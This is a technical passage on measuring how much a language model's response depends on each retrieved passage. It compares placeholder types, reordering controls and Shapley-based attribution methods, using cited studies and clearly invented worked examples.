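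| Passage | Intact | With placeholder | Deleted | Deletion drop | Replacement drop | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | −4.0 | −8.2 | −9.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Unused | −4.0 | −4.1 | −4.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Deleting the unused passage makes the response about 2.5 times less likely, enough to meet ContextCite's factor-of-two criterion for relevance. Replacing it makes the response only 10% less likely, so nearly all of the drop from deletion came from closing the gap. Closing the gap left by the used passage also lowers the response's log-probability by 0.8 nats, but replacing the used passage lowers it 42 times as much as replacing the unused one.

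The replacement drop equals the content effect, and the remainder equals the disruption effect, only if the placeholder does nothing except take up room. Suppose the real placeholder lowers the response's log-probability by h compared with such an ideal filler. The replacement drop is then too large by h and the remainder too small by h, while their sum stays the same. If h were 0.5 nats in the example, the ideal filler would have given a replacement drop of 3.7 for the used passage and −0.4 for the unused one, so the unused passage would have been slightly harmful.

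The difference between the two passages would still be 4.1 nats, because h appears in both replacement drops and cancels. Comparing passages with the same placeholder is therefore safer than interpreting one passage's replacement drop alone, provided that h is about the same in each slot. But h may differ between slots, because a placeholder's effect can depend on the rest of the prompt.

The KL argument also applies to replacement. If the response is sampled from the model on the intact prompt, the average replacement drop is positive for any placeholder that changes the output distribution. The average remainder can be positive or negative.

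### What each placeholder keeps and adds

| Placeholder | What stays the same | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Positions and length | An unusual run of blank tokens |
| Masked tokens | Positions | A jump in position numbers with nothing to read |
| Explicit marker | Label and slot, but length only with padding | A sign that text is missing |
| Neutral prose | Positions and length | New words that may affect the answer |
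| Real off-topic passage | Positions, length and the look of a document | A new subject, and sometimes a refusal |
| Same passage with its key fact edited | Almost everything, including topic and wording | A claim that competes with the original |

### Whitespace and masked tokens

Whitespace filler has no meaning, but long runs of it seriously hurt model performance in the experiments on prompt length by Du and colleagues and by Liu. Tokenizers also tend to merge spaces, so filling 200 tokens may take far more than 200 characters.

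The effect of meaningless text depends on where it goes. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) inserted meaningless tokens into prompts for a set of maths problems. The score was 72.4 without the tokens and 75.0 with them between the system prompt and the question. It fell to 69.6 when they were at the beginning of the system prompt and to 51.2 when they were at a random place in the input. At the end of the input, the score was zero because the model repeated the tokens. In a prompt that puts the question before the passages, replacing the last passage with a meaningless placeholder would put it near the end of the input, where the score was zero.

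Masking blocks attention to the passage's tokens but keeps their position numbers. If the mask applies to every later token in every layer, the model can use the same text as after a deletion. The two prompts then differ only in how the remaining tokens are numbered, so the remainder measures only the effect of renumbering. Any benefit from having fewer tokens competing for attention is counted in the replacement drop, because masking removes that competition just as deletion does.

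He, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position Engineering*, measured this renumbering effect on a larger scale. Without changing a prompt's text, they inserted up to 2,500 masked tokens in total between the instruction and the passages and between the passages and the question. They chose the best numbers of masked tokens for Llama2-13B-chat on 300 questions from each of four datasets, then tested them on 2,000 others. Accuracy rose in every case, by 2.3 to 15.4 points. The largest gain, from 31.9% to 47.3%, was on the WebQuestions dataset with one passage in the prompt.

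These gains may differ from the losses that Du and colleagues and Liu found with masked filler because the gaps were in different places. The best settings put 1,200 to 2,300 masked tokens before the passages and only 200 to 800 between the passages and the question. When He and colleagues put more than about 1,500 tokens before the question, accuracy fell sharply. In the experiments on exam questions, 30,000 masked tokens separated the evidence from what the model had to answer. So a gap in the numbering can help or hurt, and a tester can't assume which. The gap left by one 200-token passage is much smaller than most of these, so its effect is probably smaller too.

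The mask also has to cover every route from the passage to the answer. Kukreja and colleagues put an irrelevant sentence in front of a question, then blocked attention from the prompt's last token to that sentence in the heads of the model's middle layers. This raised the score of the correct answer by at most 0.17. Replacing the same heads' outputs at that token with their outputs when the sentence was absent recovered 41 to 90% of the loss in score that the sentence had caused. The sentence had evidently influenced the last token by other routes, such as earlier layers or the tokens in between. Blocking attention only from the response to the passage would likewise leave some of the passage's influence in place, and the replacement drop would be too small.

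### An explicit marker

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested how much marking a deletion affects whether a model notices it. Fu and colleagues removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave the model both the original and the shortened version, and asked it to list the missing lines. They scored the answers by F1, which falls both when the model leaves out a missing line and when it lists a line that was not removed. They then repeated the test on three models with a mark at each gap, either ten underscores or the words "missing line" in angle brackets.

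| Model | No mark | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

The "missing line" marker raised performance by a relative 41.9% on average, or about 18 points of F1. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention needs a token to attend to, which an unmarked gap does not provide. They ran each test once, without error bars, but the gains appeared for all three models on all three kinds of text.

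A marker therefore adds information, so a prompt with one differs from the intact prompt both in lacking the passage and in showing that something is missing. In a question-answering prompt, this could make the model more likely to reply that the documents are incomplete, which would lower the probability of the original response and inflate the replacement drop. *AbsenceBench* can't show how often this happens, because its models had the original text for comparison and were asked to find gaps.

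The low scores without a mark are mildly reassuring about plain deletion. A model that often misses a gap when it's given the original text is unlikely to detect one when it's given only the shortened prompt. But the models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may detect more gaps.

A marker is also much shorter than the passage it replaces, and repeating it to fill 200 tokens would make a very odd prompt. A marker is the right choice when the deployed system also leaves one. For example, software that trims old tool outputs from an agent's history may replace them with a short note, and a test of that trimming should use the same note.

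### Neutral prose

Replacing a passage with ordinary, neutral sentences avoids the oddness of blanks and markers. Liu's neutral filler of numbers and repeated sentences barely reduced the performance of most of the small models he tested. But text that looks neutral can still affect the answer. Kukreja and colleagues report the following changes in the score of "Berlin", before conversion to probabilities, when different sentences precede "The capital of Germany is".

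| Sentence in front | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The sentence about France raised the score of the right answer even though it contains nothing about Germany, probably because it is an example of the kind of completion the prompt needs. The sentence about computers lowered the score. A placeholder with the same form as the evidence could therefore support the response, and the score would then drop too little when the placeholder replaces the evidence. Each sentence was the only text before the question, so one placeholder among ten passages would probably have a smaller effect.

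The same study traced part of the harm to attention heads that copy words from the context, relevant or not, and so make those words more likely to appear in the answer. Neutral prose should therefore contain nothing that could answer the question. If the question is when the bridge opened, the prose should contain no years and, to be safe, no other numbers.

Neutral prose has a practical advantage because the tester can write one long text and cut it to the length of each passage. The placeholder's own effect is then more nearly constant across the comparison, which is required for h to cancel.

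### Random documents as filler

A real passage on another subject from the same collection matches the original's length, style and layout. Researchers have studied such passages mostly by adding them to prompts. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) started this line of work with *The Power of Noise*. They gave models one passage that contained the answer and added random 100-word Wikipedia passages.

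Llama-2 7B answered 56.4% of the questions correctly when given only the answer passage. Accuracy fell to 34.7% with 18 random passages between the answer passage and the question. When the random passages came first, so that the answer passage stayed next to the question, accuracy was 55.9%, and with 14 of them it reached 58.6%. The gain was larger for MPT-7B, whose accuracy rose from 21.5% to about 29%. The headline improvement of "up to 35%" is relative, equivalent to about 7 percentage points, and came from adding random passages to those retrieved by a search system.

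Cuconasu and colleagues also tried Reddit posts and strings of random words as filler, and found that both improved accuracy. Passages on the question's topic that lacked the answer clearly reduced it. Adding just one before the answer passage lowered Llama-2's accuracy to 42.8%. Cuconasu and colleagues tentatively suggested that random text might prevent attention from collapsing onto too few tokens.

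Later work suggests the gains were a side effect of the test's design. The original prompt told models to answer in at most five tokens or to output "NO-RES" if no document held the answer, and the software cut off every output after 15 tokens. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the effect under those conditions and then relaxed them one at a time. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the answer passage next to the question.

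| Set-up | Answer passage alone | 14 random passages added |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 15-token limit | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| With the model's chat format | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Chat format and 100-token limit | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Same, without the five-token and "NO-RES" instructions | 87.0 | 85.1 |

In the original set-up, 73.6% of this model's outputs were empty form-filling text, such as a row of underscores, and nearly all of those were wrong. Adding random passages made these failures rarer, so the passages appeared to help. With the chat format but the same 15-token limit, truncation affected the longer prompts more, so the passages appeared to hurt. In the last set-up, all five models that Mazuryk and colleagues tested lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points when 14 random passages were added. With a second revised prompt, the effect ranged from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 2.2.

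In the last row, 14 off-topic passages change accuracy by a couple of points, so one such placeholder among several passages should do little harm as long as the evidence remains. However, Mazuryk and colleagues did not test a single random passage with the revised prompts. In the original set-up, adding one random passage lowered Llama-2's accuracy by 7.8 points in the 2024 experiments and by 7.7 in their reproduction, before further ones brought it back up. The other rows show how strongly the effect of filler can depend on the instructions and the output limit. Scoring the original response avoids truncated outputs because the model generates nothing, but an instruction that offers a refusal as an option can still influence the score.

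When the tested passage is the only relevant one, the main danger of replacing it is that the model will refuse to answer. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) took questions that a model could answer without any documents and added a single document retrieved for a different question. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma3-27B then declined to use what it knew, abstaining on 97.6% of the questions and answering 1.7% correctly. The base version still answered 89.4% correctly.

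An off-topic placeholder could produce a badly misleading split in this situation. Suppose a prompt contains one passage and the model already knows the answer. The response's log-probability is −0.1 with the passage, −0.3 with no passage, and −4.0 with an off-topic placeholder, because the placeholder makes the model prefer to abstain. The deletion drop is 0.2 nats, which splits into a replacement drop of 3.9 and a remainder of −3.7. Someone who took the replacement drop for the content effect would wrongly conclude that the response depended heavily on the passage, when the model hardly needed it.

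The risk is smaller when other relevant passages remain. Yeh and Li also combined one relevant document with three random ones, and found that the relevant document largely prevented the random ones from changing the model's internal state. An off-topic placeholder is therefore more reliable for replacing passages the response doesn't depend on than for replacing the one it does.

The choice of random passage also adds noise. A passage may mention the answer or a competing one, so the tester should search each candidate for both. Averaging the scores from several random passages, for example five per slot, reduces the influence of any one passage.

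### Editing the key fact

The closest match for a passage is the same passage with one fact changed. If "opened in 1931" becomes "opened in 1926", the topic, style, length and label stay the same, and nearly every reference from neighbouring passages still works. Abbas and colleagues did this to distinguish answers based on the passages from answers based on memory.

*RAG-Stress* (October 2026) is the most detailed recent example. It first asked 15 systems each question without documents and recorded which questions each system answered correctly. It then changed one assertion in the evidence to support a particular wrong answer of the same type as the correct one. The misleading rate is the share of previously correct answers that switched to that wrong answer.

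The researchers gave each system the edited evidence under two instructions. The strict one made the documents the primary source of truth even when they seemed mistaken, and the soft one let the system override them with its own knowledge. On TriviaQA-RC, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents, GPT-5.6 adopted the false answer on about 20% of the questions under the strict instruction and about 8% under the soft one. Averaged over all systems, the gap was 10.9 to 13.5 points on three question-answering datasets. A passage's measured influence therefore depends on the instruction, so a test that edits passages should keep the instruction from the original prompt.

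The researchers also moved the answer to the beginning, middle or end of the evidence text, while keeping the documents in the same order. Under the strict instruction, the average misleading rates on TriviaQA-RC were 31.4% at the beginning, 30.3% in the middle and 37.0% at the end. The other two datasets had the same ordering. In a separate check on two models with 300 questions each, false answers at the end misled the models more often than those in the middle, by 10.9 and 9.6 points under the strict instruction. The difference between beginning and middle was within the margin of error, as were all the differences under the soft instruction. Only the stronger effect of the end position is well supported, and only for strict prompts. This is enough reason to edit a fact in place instead of moving it to another sentence.

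Human annotators checked 1,000 edited passages and found that 88.1% supported the intended wrong answer, kept the original relation between the facts, read fluently and did not leak the right answer. Someone testing a single prompt can check these four things by reading the edited passage.

The main limitation is that an edit adds a rival claim, so it measures the effect of making the passage false rather than the effect of removing it. Suppose the response "1931" has probability 0.90 under the intact prompt and 0.30 when neutral prose replaces the passage, because the model has partly memorized the date. When the passage says 1926, the probability falls to 0.02. The log probability drops by 1.10 nats with the neutral prose and 3.81 nats with the edit. The extra 2.71 nats come from the influence of "1926", which would not be in the prompt if the passage were missing.

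Replacing a passage can also understate how much the model relied on it. A model that knows the fact may keep its answer when the replacement contradicts it. This shows that the model can answer without the original passage, but it may still have relied on that passage when it first responded. Under the soft instruction, the seven commercial models in *RAG-Stress* adopted the false answer on only 8 to 13% of questions on average, depending on its position.

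A tester can remove the fact without introducing a rival answer by changing "The bridge opened in 1931" to "The bridge opened on schedule". The edited passage is still not neutral, because it is on the right topic but lacks the answer. *The Power of Noise* calls such passages distracting and found that adding several of them lowered accuracy far more than adding random ones. The drop in accuracy after this edit may therefore come from both losing the fact and adding a distractor.

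### Choosing a placeholder

The right choice depends on what the tester wants to know. A developer deciding whether to cut a passage needs no placeholder. For testing whether a response depends on a passage's content, the best starting point is neutral prose or an off-topic passage of matched length. For testing whether a particular date or name came from the passage, changing that value is more direct, especially if the tester generates a new response and checks whether the changed value appears in it. Masking the tokens helps measure how much of the drop from deletion comes from renumbering the positions, but the tester needs enough access to the model to apply the mask. Whitespace has no clear advantage over the other replacements.

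Whichever kind the tester chooses, one placeholder can't reveal its own effect. Using two, P₁ and P₂, helps because their replacement drops differ by

[f(C) − f(P₁)] − [f(C) − f(P₂)] = f(P₂) − f(P₁),

where f(P₁) and f(P₂) are the scores with each placeholder in the slot. The intact prompt has cancelled, so any disagreement is due entirely to the placeholders.

| Passage | Neutral prose | Off-topic passage | Reading |
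|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 3.6 | The response depends on A |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | Little sign of dependence on B |
| C | 0.2 | 2.9 | At least one placeholder is distorting the score |

In this invented example, the two replacement drops for passage A differ by 0.6 nats, but both lead to the same conclusion. The tester can't draw a conclusion about passage C yet. They could generate a fresh answer with the off-topic passage in the slot to see whether the model is now refusing to answer, and try a few other off-topic passages to see whether the result depends on that particular one.

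Agreement between two placeholders is only useful if they have different weaknesses. For example, whitespace and a string of meaningless symbols could agree because both are equally strange to the model, and neutral prose and an off-topic passage could agree because both lead the model to refuse. An off-topic passage and masked tokens make a stronger pair, since the passage leaves no jump in the position numbers and the masked tokens give the model nothing new to read. A tester without access to the model's attention can pair an off-topic passage with a copy of the original that omits the fact, since only the edited copy keeps the topic.

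## Reordering the passages as a control

A placeholder keeps the other passages in place, but it adds new text that can affect the model's output. Reordering avoids this because every prompt contains only the original passages. The tester rearranges them before deleting one, so that the deletion either doesn't change the important distances or has a positional effect that averages out.

### Moving the tested passage to the front

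The simplest version moves only the tested passage. The earlier prompt has an instruction, ten passages of 200 tokens each and a question at the end. To test passage 4, the tester moves it to the first slot, which gives the order 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, and then deletes it. The deletion moves the other nine passages and the question 200 tokens towards the start. The distances among them stay the same, and so does the rotary part of the attention scores between them. Only their distances to the instruction change.

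The prompt that remains is the one that plain deletion already produces, so the tester has already scored it. The control needs one extra run per passage, to score the prompt with that passage at the front. For ten passages this raises the total from 11 runs to 20, because passage 1 is already in first place. The new score splits the deletion drop into two parts:

f(C) − f(C without passage) = [f(C) − f(C with passage first)] + [f(C with passage first) − f(C without passage)].

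The first bracket is the effect of moving the passage, and the second is the front drop, the effect of deleting it from the first slot.

In an earlier example, passage 9 contained the evidence and passage 10 was irrelevant, but deleting passage 10 put the evidence next to the question and made the response much more likely. With the control, the (invented) numbers might be as follows.

| Prompt | Order of passages | Probability of the response | Log-probability |
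|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 to 10 | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| Passage 10 first | 10, then 1 to 9 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| Passage 10 deleted | 1 to 9 | 0.82 | −0.20 |

The deletion drop is −0.60 nats, but the front drop is −0.01. Almost all of the apparent harm from passage 10 came from its position between the evidence and the question.

The drawback is that the front drop measures the passage's effect in the first slot, where the model may use it more or less than it did in the original prompt. In the invented position curve for ten passages, the log-probability of the reference answer was −0.50 with the evidence in slot 1, −0.95 in slot 5 and −0.20 in slot 10. The front drop would therefore overstate the importance of evidence from slot 5 by 0.45 nats and understate the importance of evidence from slot 10 by 0.30 nats. The control is most useful for passages the tester suspects are irrelevant, because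 a passage the model ignores should have a front drop near zero.

For responses sampled from the intact prompt, the KL argument applies to the first bracket, because moving a passage also changes the prompt. The bracket's average can't be negative, so the front drop is on average no larger than the deletion drop. The average front drop can be positive or negative, because the responses weren't sampled from either of the two prompts it compares.

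Even with this control, deleting a passage still shortens the prompt and removes any competition from that passage. The second passage also becomes the first in the list, which matters if the model favours the first document whatever its distance. *RoToR* (2025) traces order dependence in decoder-only models to both the position encoding and the rule that each token can draw only on earlier ones. Moving a passage to the front addresses the first cause but can worsen the second. With passage 4 at the front, passages 1 to 3 can draw on it, so the front drop may include an influence on them that was impossible in the original prompt.

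Each passage should keep its original label when it moves, or the label effects described earlier will return. The question also has to come after the passages. If it comes first, deleting the first passage brings the question closer to all the others. To avoid this, the tester would have to put the tested passage before the question, which makes for an odd prompt.

### Averaging over many orders

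The tester can shuffle all the passages, delete the tested one, measure the drop, and repeat this with many orders, rather than choose one slot for the tested passage. The average drop estimates what the passage contributes regardless of order.

When the order is random, the evidence is equally likely to be in any slot. The average log-probability over the ten slots of the invented position curve is −0.76. If the curve for nine passages is the same with one middle slot missing, its average is −0.74. Deleting an irrelevant passage then causes an average drop of −0.02 nats, compared with −0.60 for passage 10 in the original order. This small drop remains because the shorter list has one fewer unfavourable middle slot.

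Ten passages have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the tester can run only some of them. With 20 random orders, the tester needs 20 runs for the full prompts and 200 for the shortened ones. If the drops vary between orders with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average has a standard error of about 0.11. Rotations need fewer runs. They move passages from the end of the list to the start, one at a time, so each passage occupies every slot once. The ten rotations take 100 different prompts, but most passages keep the same neighbours, so effects that depend on which passages are next to each other don't average out.

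The spread across orders matters as much as the average. One passage might have a drop of about 0.5 nats in all 20 orders. Another might have a drop of 2.5 nats in the four orders that put it in one of the last two slots and zero in the rest, which gives the same average. The first passage has a modest influence wherever it appears, while the model uses the second only when it is near the question. A tester should report the average, the spread and the drop in the original order, since the model wrote the response with that order. If the original drop is far outside the range of the others, position probably explains much of it.

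*Inference Scaling for Bridging Retrieval and Augmented Generation* (2024) uses shuffled orders to improve answers. Its method, Mixture-of-Intervention, runs the model on several permutations of the retrieved passages in parallel, then uses the outputs to estimate the position bias and how useful each passage is once that bias is removed.

### Shapley values

Averaging over orders still deletes one passage at a time, so it doesn't help when two passages carry the same fact. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, handles this case better. It divides the payoff of a cooperative game among the players according to what each adds to different groups of the others. In context attribution, the players are usually passages, and the payoff v(S) can be the log-probability of the response when the prompt contains only the passages in the set S. For n passages, the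 Shapley value of passage i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of passages that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of passages in S. The weights have a simple interpretation. Suppose the passages join an empty prompt one at a time in a random sequence. The Shapley value is the average change in the log-probability when passage i joins.

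Suppose passages A and B both give the bridge's opening year. The response "1931" has a log-probability of −3.0 with neither passage and −0.1 with either one or both, so deleting just one passage causes no drop. But whichever passage is added first contributes 2.9 nats and the other contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1.45. Similarly, each of the three rival river codes in Liu's experiment has a Shapley value of about −0.82, which is a third of their combined effect and much larger in magnitude than its single-deletion drop.

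The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies to the problem of dividing revenue among the documents behind a model's summary:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the total payoff.
- Symmetry: documents that contribute equally to every group have equal values.
- Null document: a document that never adds anything has a value of zero.
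- Additivity: if two payoffs are added together, each document's values add too.

None of these conditions concerns the order of passages. The formula assigns one payoff to each set of passages, and in practice the chosen passages usually keep their original order. If the tester deletes the others, each smaller prompt also has the position shifts described earlier. The random sequence in the definition only serves to average over sets and doesn't rearrange the prompt. A Shapley value therefore corrects for redundancy but still mixes the effect of a passage's text with the effect of its position.

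### Separate scores for presence and order

Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, separate the effect of an element's presence from the effect of its position by treating them as two players, so a sentence of n words becomes a game with 2n players. Removing a presence player replaces the word, for example with a random word or a mask. Removing a position player allows the word to be placed at random in the sentence. Each player gets its own Shapley value, and the values add up to the difference between the model's output for the full sentence and its output for an empty baseline.

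There are two ways to shuffle words with missing position players. For example, suppose that in the sequence a, b, c, d, only the position players of a and b are present. In the absolute version, a and b stay in the first two places, so the only new order is a, b, d, c. In the relative version, a and b stay together in the same order but can shift as a pair, so c, a, b, d is also possible. Comparing the two versions shows whether the model relies on a word's exact place or only on its place relative to other words.

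Lu and Datta first tested the method on small networks they had trained on sequences of eight symbols. The first network detected a repeated symbol at the start, the second a repeated adjacent symbol anywhere, and the third any repeated symbol. For sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, ordinary Shapley values were identical for all three networks and assigned all the credit to the first two symbols. The new method also assigned credit to those symbols' positions in the first two networks, but not in the third, where position is irrelevant.

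The language tests used BERT and similar models from about 2018 to 2020. One BERT model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, wrongly accepted that "The doctors visited the lawyers" implies "The lawyers visited the doctors". The nouns the two sentences share had large positive scores for this answer, and the negative scores for word order were too small to outweigh them.

Lu and Datta put a single symbol, such as a punctuation mark, in front of sentences in which a model had to choose the right verb form. On one of two sentence types, DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. The symbol may itself have caused some of the drop, but it also moved every word by one place, and this family of models learns a separate embedding for each absolute position. Moving every word by the same amount can change such a model's answer, so the front control is safer with rotary encoding.

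In principle, the method could be applied to passages. Ten passages would need 20 players, which have more than a million subsets, so the tester would have to sample them. Lu and Datta worked with short sentences, and there is little reason to assume that their findings about BERT carry over to long prompts and current models.

### A score for every passage in every slot

*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) scores each item in each possible position, which gives a matrix with one row per item and one column per position. To compute the entry for item i in position ℓ, the method considers every order that puts i in that position and every subset of the items that contains i. It masks the items outside the subset, measures how much the model's output changes when i is masked as well, and averages these changes with Shapley weights.

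Two numbers summarise each row. The value score is the row's average, which estimates what the item contributes regardless of its position. The position score is the slope of the straight line that best fits the row, so it is positive if the item raises the output more when it comes later. The slope can be zero even when position matters a lot, for example if a passage helps a great deal in the first and last slots and very little in the middle. For language models with U-shaped position curves, the full row is therefore more informative than its slope.

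Hill and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which a player draws six items in the order hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove. Each hat is worth 3 if the player draws it after the bag, and nothing otherwise. A pair of gloves is worth 2 after the bag, but two right gloves don't make a pair. The sequence earns nothing because all the hats come before the bag. Every item has an ordinary Shapley value of zero. Working through the definition gives the following OrdShap scores.

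| Item | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 | Value score | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, a hat in slot 4 comes after the bag in three-fifths of the possible orders. The bag has an even chance of being among the items already kept, so the hat's expected contribution is 3 × 3/5 × 1/2, or 0.9. (The paper's text describes the hat's position score as negative, which contradicts its own payoffs and probably refers to the bag.)

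Hill and colleagues conclude that the hats and the bag do contribute but that their positions hide it, which is true of the game in general. As an account of what earned the payoff in this particular sequence, however, the zeros are correct, because removing any item from it changes nothing. The same applies to a prompt. If the model ignored a passage in slot 6, a high value score shows that the model could have used the passage in another slot, not that the response relied on it. The passage's score in its original slot is more relevant, although OrdShap averages even that score over random orders of the other passages.

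The only experiment on natural language used IMDB film reviews and a DistilBERT model that classifies a review as positive or negative. The researchers gave each sentence in 200 reviews a value score. To check these scores, they kept only the highest-scoring sentences, masked the rest, shuffled the result and recorded how often the classification matched the original. This match rate is the inclusion score in the table, and higher is better. For the exclusion score, they masked the highest-scoring sentences instead, so lower is better.

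| Method | Inclusion | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| OrdShap value score | 0.866 | 0.779 |
| KernelSHAP, an approximation of ordinary Shapley values | 0.863 | 0.766 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.855 | 0.784 |
| Random scores | 0.797 | 0.849 |

On sentiment classification, OrdShap was barely better than leave-one-out, and KernelSHAP beat it on exclusion. When the researchers moved sentences towards the beginning or end according to their position scores, the classifier's output hardly changed. Sentiment seems to depend little on sentence order, so methods that ignore order were at little disadvantage. OrdShap's advantage was clearer on hospital records, where the order of tests and medications carries information. In predicting whether patients would stay at least three days, its exclusion score on one dataset was 0.573, compared with 0.618 for leave-one-out (lower is better).

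OrdShap masks items and leaves the masks in place, so it keeps the sequence length constant but has the problems of placeholders. Hill and colleagues link its value score to the Sanchez-Bergantiños value, an extension of the Shapley value for ordered groups. The most direct version of this link assumes that a masked item carries no information and can move anywhere in the sequence without affecting the output. The experiments with meaningless tokens in prompts suggest that language models often violate this assumption, since the same tokens helped in one position and did serious harm in another. The scores are still well defined without this assumption, but they also average in the effects of the masks at each position.

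The exact calculation is impractical because ten passages have about 3.7 billion combinations of order and subset. Hill and colleagues' approximation estimates the value and position scores of all items at once from a sample. With 100 subsets and ten orders for each, it would take about 1,000 runs. A tester interested in one passage can instead extend the front control by keeping the other passages in their original order and inserting the tested one in each slot in turn. Deleting that passage from any of the ten versions leaves the same shortened prompt, so testing every slot takes only nine extra runs.

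### Attributions in ranked and shuffled prompts

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, compared attributions for documents in a search system's order and in random order. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B ten documents per question, typically 50 to 90 words each. They approximated each document's Shapley value for every token of the answer, using about 100 prompts with different subsets of the documents.

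When the documents were in ranked order, all three models had higher average attributions for the first few documents. When the same documents were shuffled, the averages were roughly equal across positions. The researchers conclude that these models can avoid favouring early documents when the prompt is short.

The ranked result can't show a position effect by itself, because the search system puts the documents it ranks as most relevant first. The prompt also described the documents as "ranked from highest to lowest relevance", which could have led the models to rely on the first ones. The shuffled prompts appear to have kept this description. If so, the flat averages are stronger evidence against a position effect, because the models didn't favour the early documents even when the prompt wrongly described them as the most relevant.

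Two other arrangements help to separate the effect of a document's position from the effect of its content. The researchers put five retrieved documents before five random ones, then put the random ones first. They measured the rank correlation between a document's attribution and how early it came in the prompt. For Llama on QAMPARI, a set of questions with several answers each, the correlation with one of the two search systems was 0.65 when the retrieved documents came first and −0.46 when they came last. In the shuffled order it was 0.09. Attribution was mostly higher for the retrieved documents even when they were at the back of the list. The correlation was weaker in that arrangement, which might reflect some preference for early documents, or the design, because the top-ranked document was then in slot 6, close to the middle.

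These results suggest that position may cause little systematic distortion in tests with ten short documents and a similar model. They are weaker evidence about any single prompt, because an average that is flat across positions can hide opposite effects in different prompts. On a set of conversational questions, the correlation for Qwen in shuffled prompts was 0.24, so its attributions may have slightly favoured earlier documents.

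### Removing order from the model

A more radical approach is to change how the model reads the passages, so that their order no longer affects the result. Liu, Achille and colleagues (2025) did this in *PICASO* with Mamba-2, a state space model. Such models compress everything read so far into a fixed-size state instead of using attention, and later text tends to weaken the trace of earlier text.

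PICASO processes each passage separately and combines the resulting states with simple arithmetic. An intermediate version, CASO, approximates the state the model would reach by reading the passages in sequence, so it still depends on their order. PICASO averages CASO's result over either all orders or only rotations. Averaging over rotations takes less computation, but the result can still change under an order that isn't a rotation of the original.

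In an appendix, the researchers used leave-one-out to find the relevant passage for questions from MS MARCO, a dataset built from search queries. They selected the passage whose removal made the correct answer least likely. The table gives the precision, which is the share of selected passages that were relevant.

| How the model combined the passages | Depends on order? | Precision |
|---|---|---|
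| Ordinary concatenation | Yes | 0.690 |
| Simple average of the separate states | No | 0.629 |
| CASO | Yes | 0.725 |
| PICASO, all orders | No | 0.731 |
| PICASO, rotations | Partly | 0.732 |

Liu, Achille and colleagues' figures suggest that order independence contributed little to the improvement over concatenation, although they attribute the improvement to it. CASO, which depends on order, accounts for 0.035 of the 0.042 gain. Averaging over orders adds only 0.006 or 0.007, and the paper reports no margins of error for these figures. The simple average is also independent of order, and it did worst. One possible reason for CASO's advantage is that the model processes each passage on its own, so deleting one can't change how it processed the others. If that is right, the experiment is better evidence about interactions between passages than about their positions.

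Researchers have also tried to reduce order dependence in Transformers. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) presents PINE, which lets documents draw on one another in both directions, ranks them by importance and treats the more important ones as closer. The same documents should then produce the same output in any order. *Stable-RAG* (2026) describes another approach, Pos2Distill, which retrains a model to perform equally well whether the useful text is in a favourable or unfavourable position.

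These methods are of limited help in judging an existing response, because they change the model, and the original may use the passages differently. Deletion can also still cause position effects with PINE. If the deleted document was the one PINE ranked most important, the next one takes its place and moves closer. The methods suit a developer who is willing to deploy the modified model and wants its attributions to depend less on an arbitrary order.

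### When the order is part of the content

All these controls assume that the passages would mean the same in any order. That is usually reasonable for documents from a search system, although their ranking may carry information. If the instruction says that the documents are in order of relevance, shuffling them makes that statement false, so the tester should remove it from every version of the prompt and generate a new response to test.

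The assumption can fail in conversations. Suppose a user first asks for distances in miles and later asks for kilometres, and the response uses kilometres. Moving the second request to the front makes miles the latest instruction, so the response becomes unlikely even though the model understood both prompts correctly. The front drop would then be small or negative, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the model ignored the request for kilometres. In agent transcripts, reordering can also put a tool's output before the call that produced it, which makes no sense and causes some software to reject the prompt.

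Chronologies depend on order when the entries have no dates. If one note says that the bridge's toll is 5 cents and a later one says 10 cents, a reader takes the second as current, so swapping them changes the correct answer. Reordering can also break an argument, since "therefore" needs its premises first. Position isn't always a nuisance. In the hospital records studied by Hill and colleagues, a bedside glucose test had a high ordinary Shapley score, but OrdShap indicated that this was mainly due to its position, and a later test pointed to a longer stay. Averaging over orders would hide information that the model was right to use.

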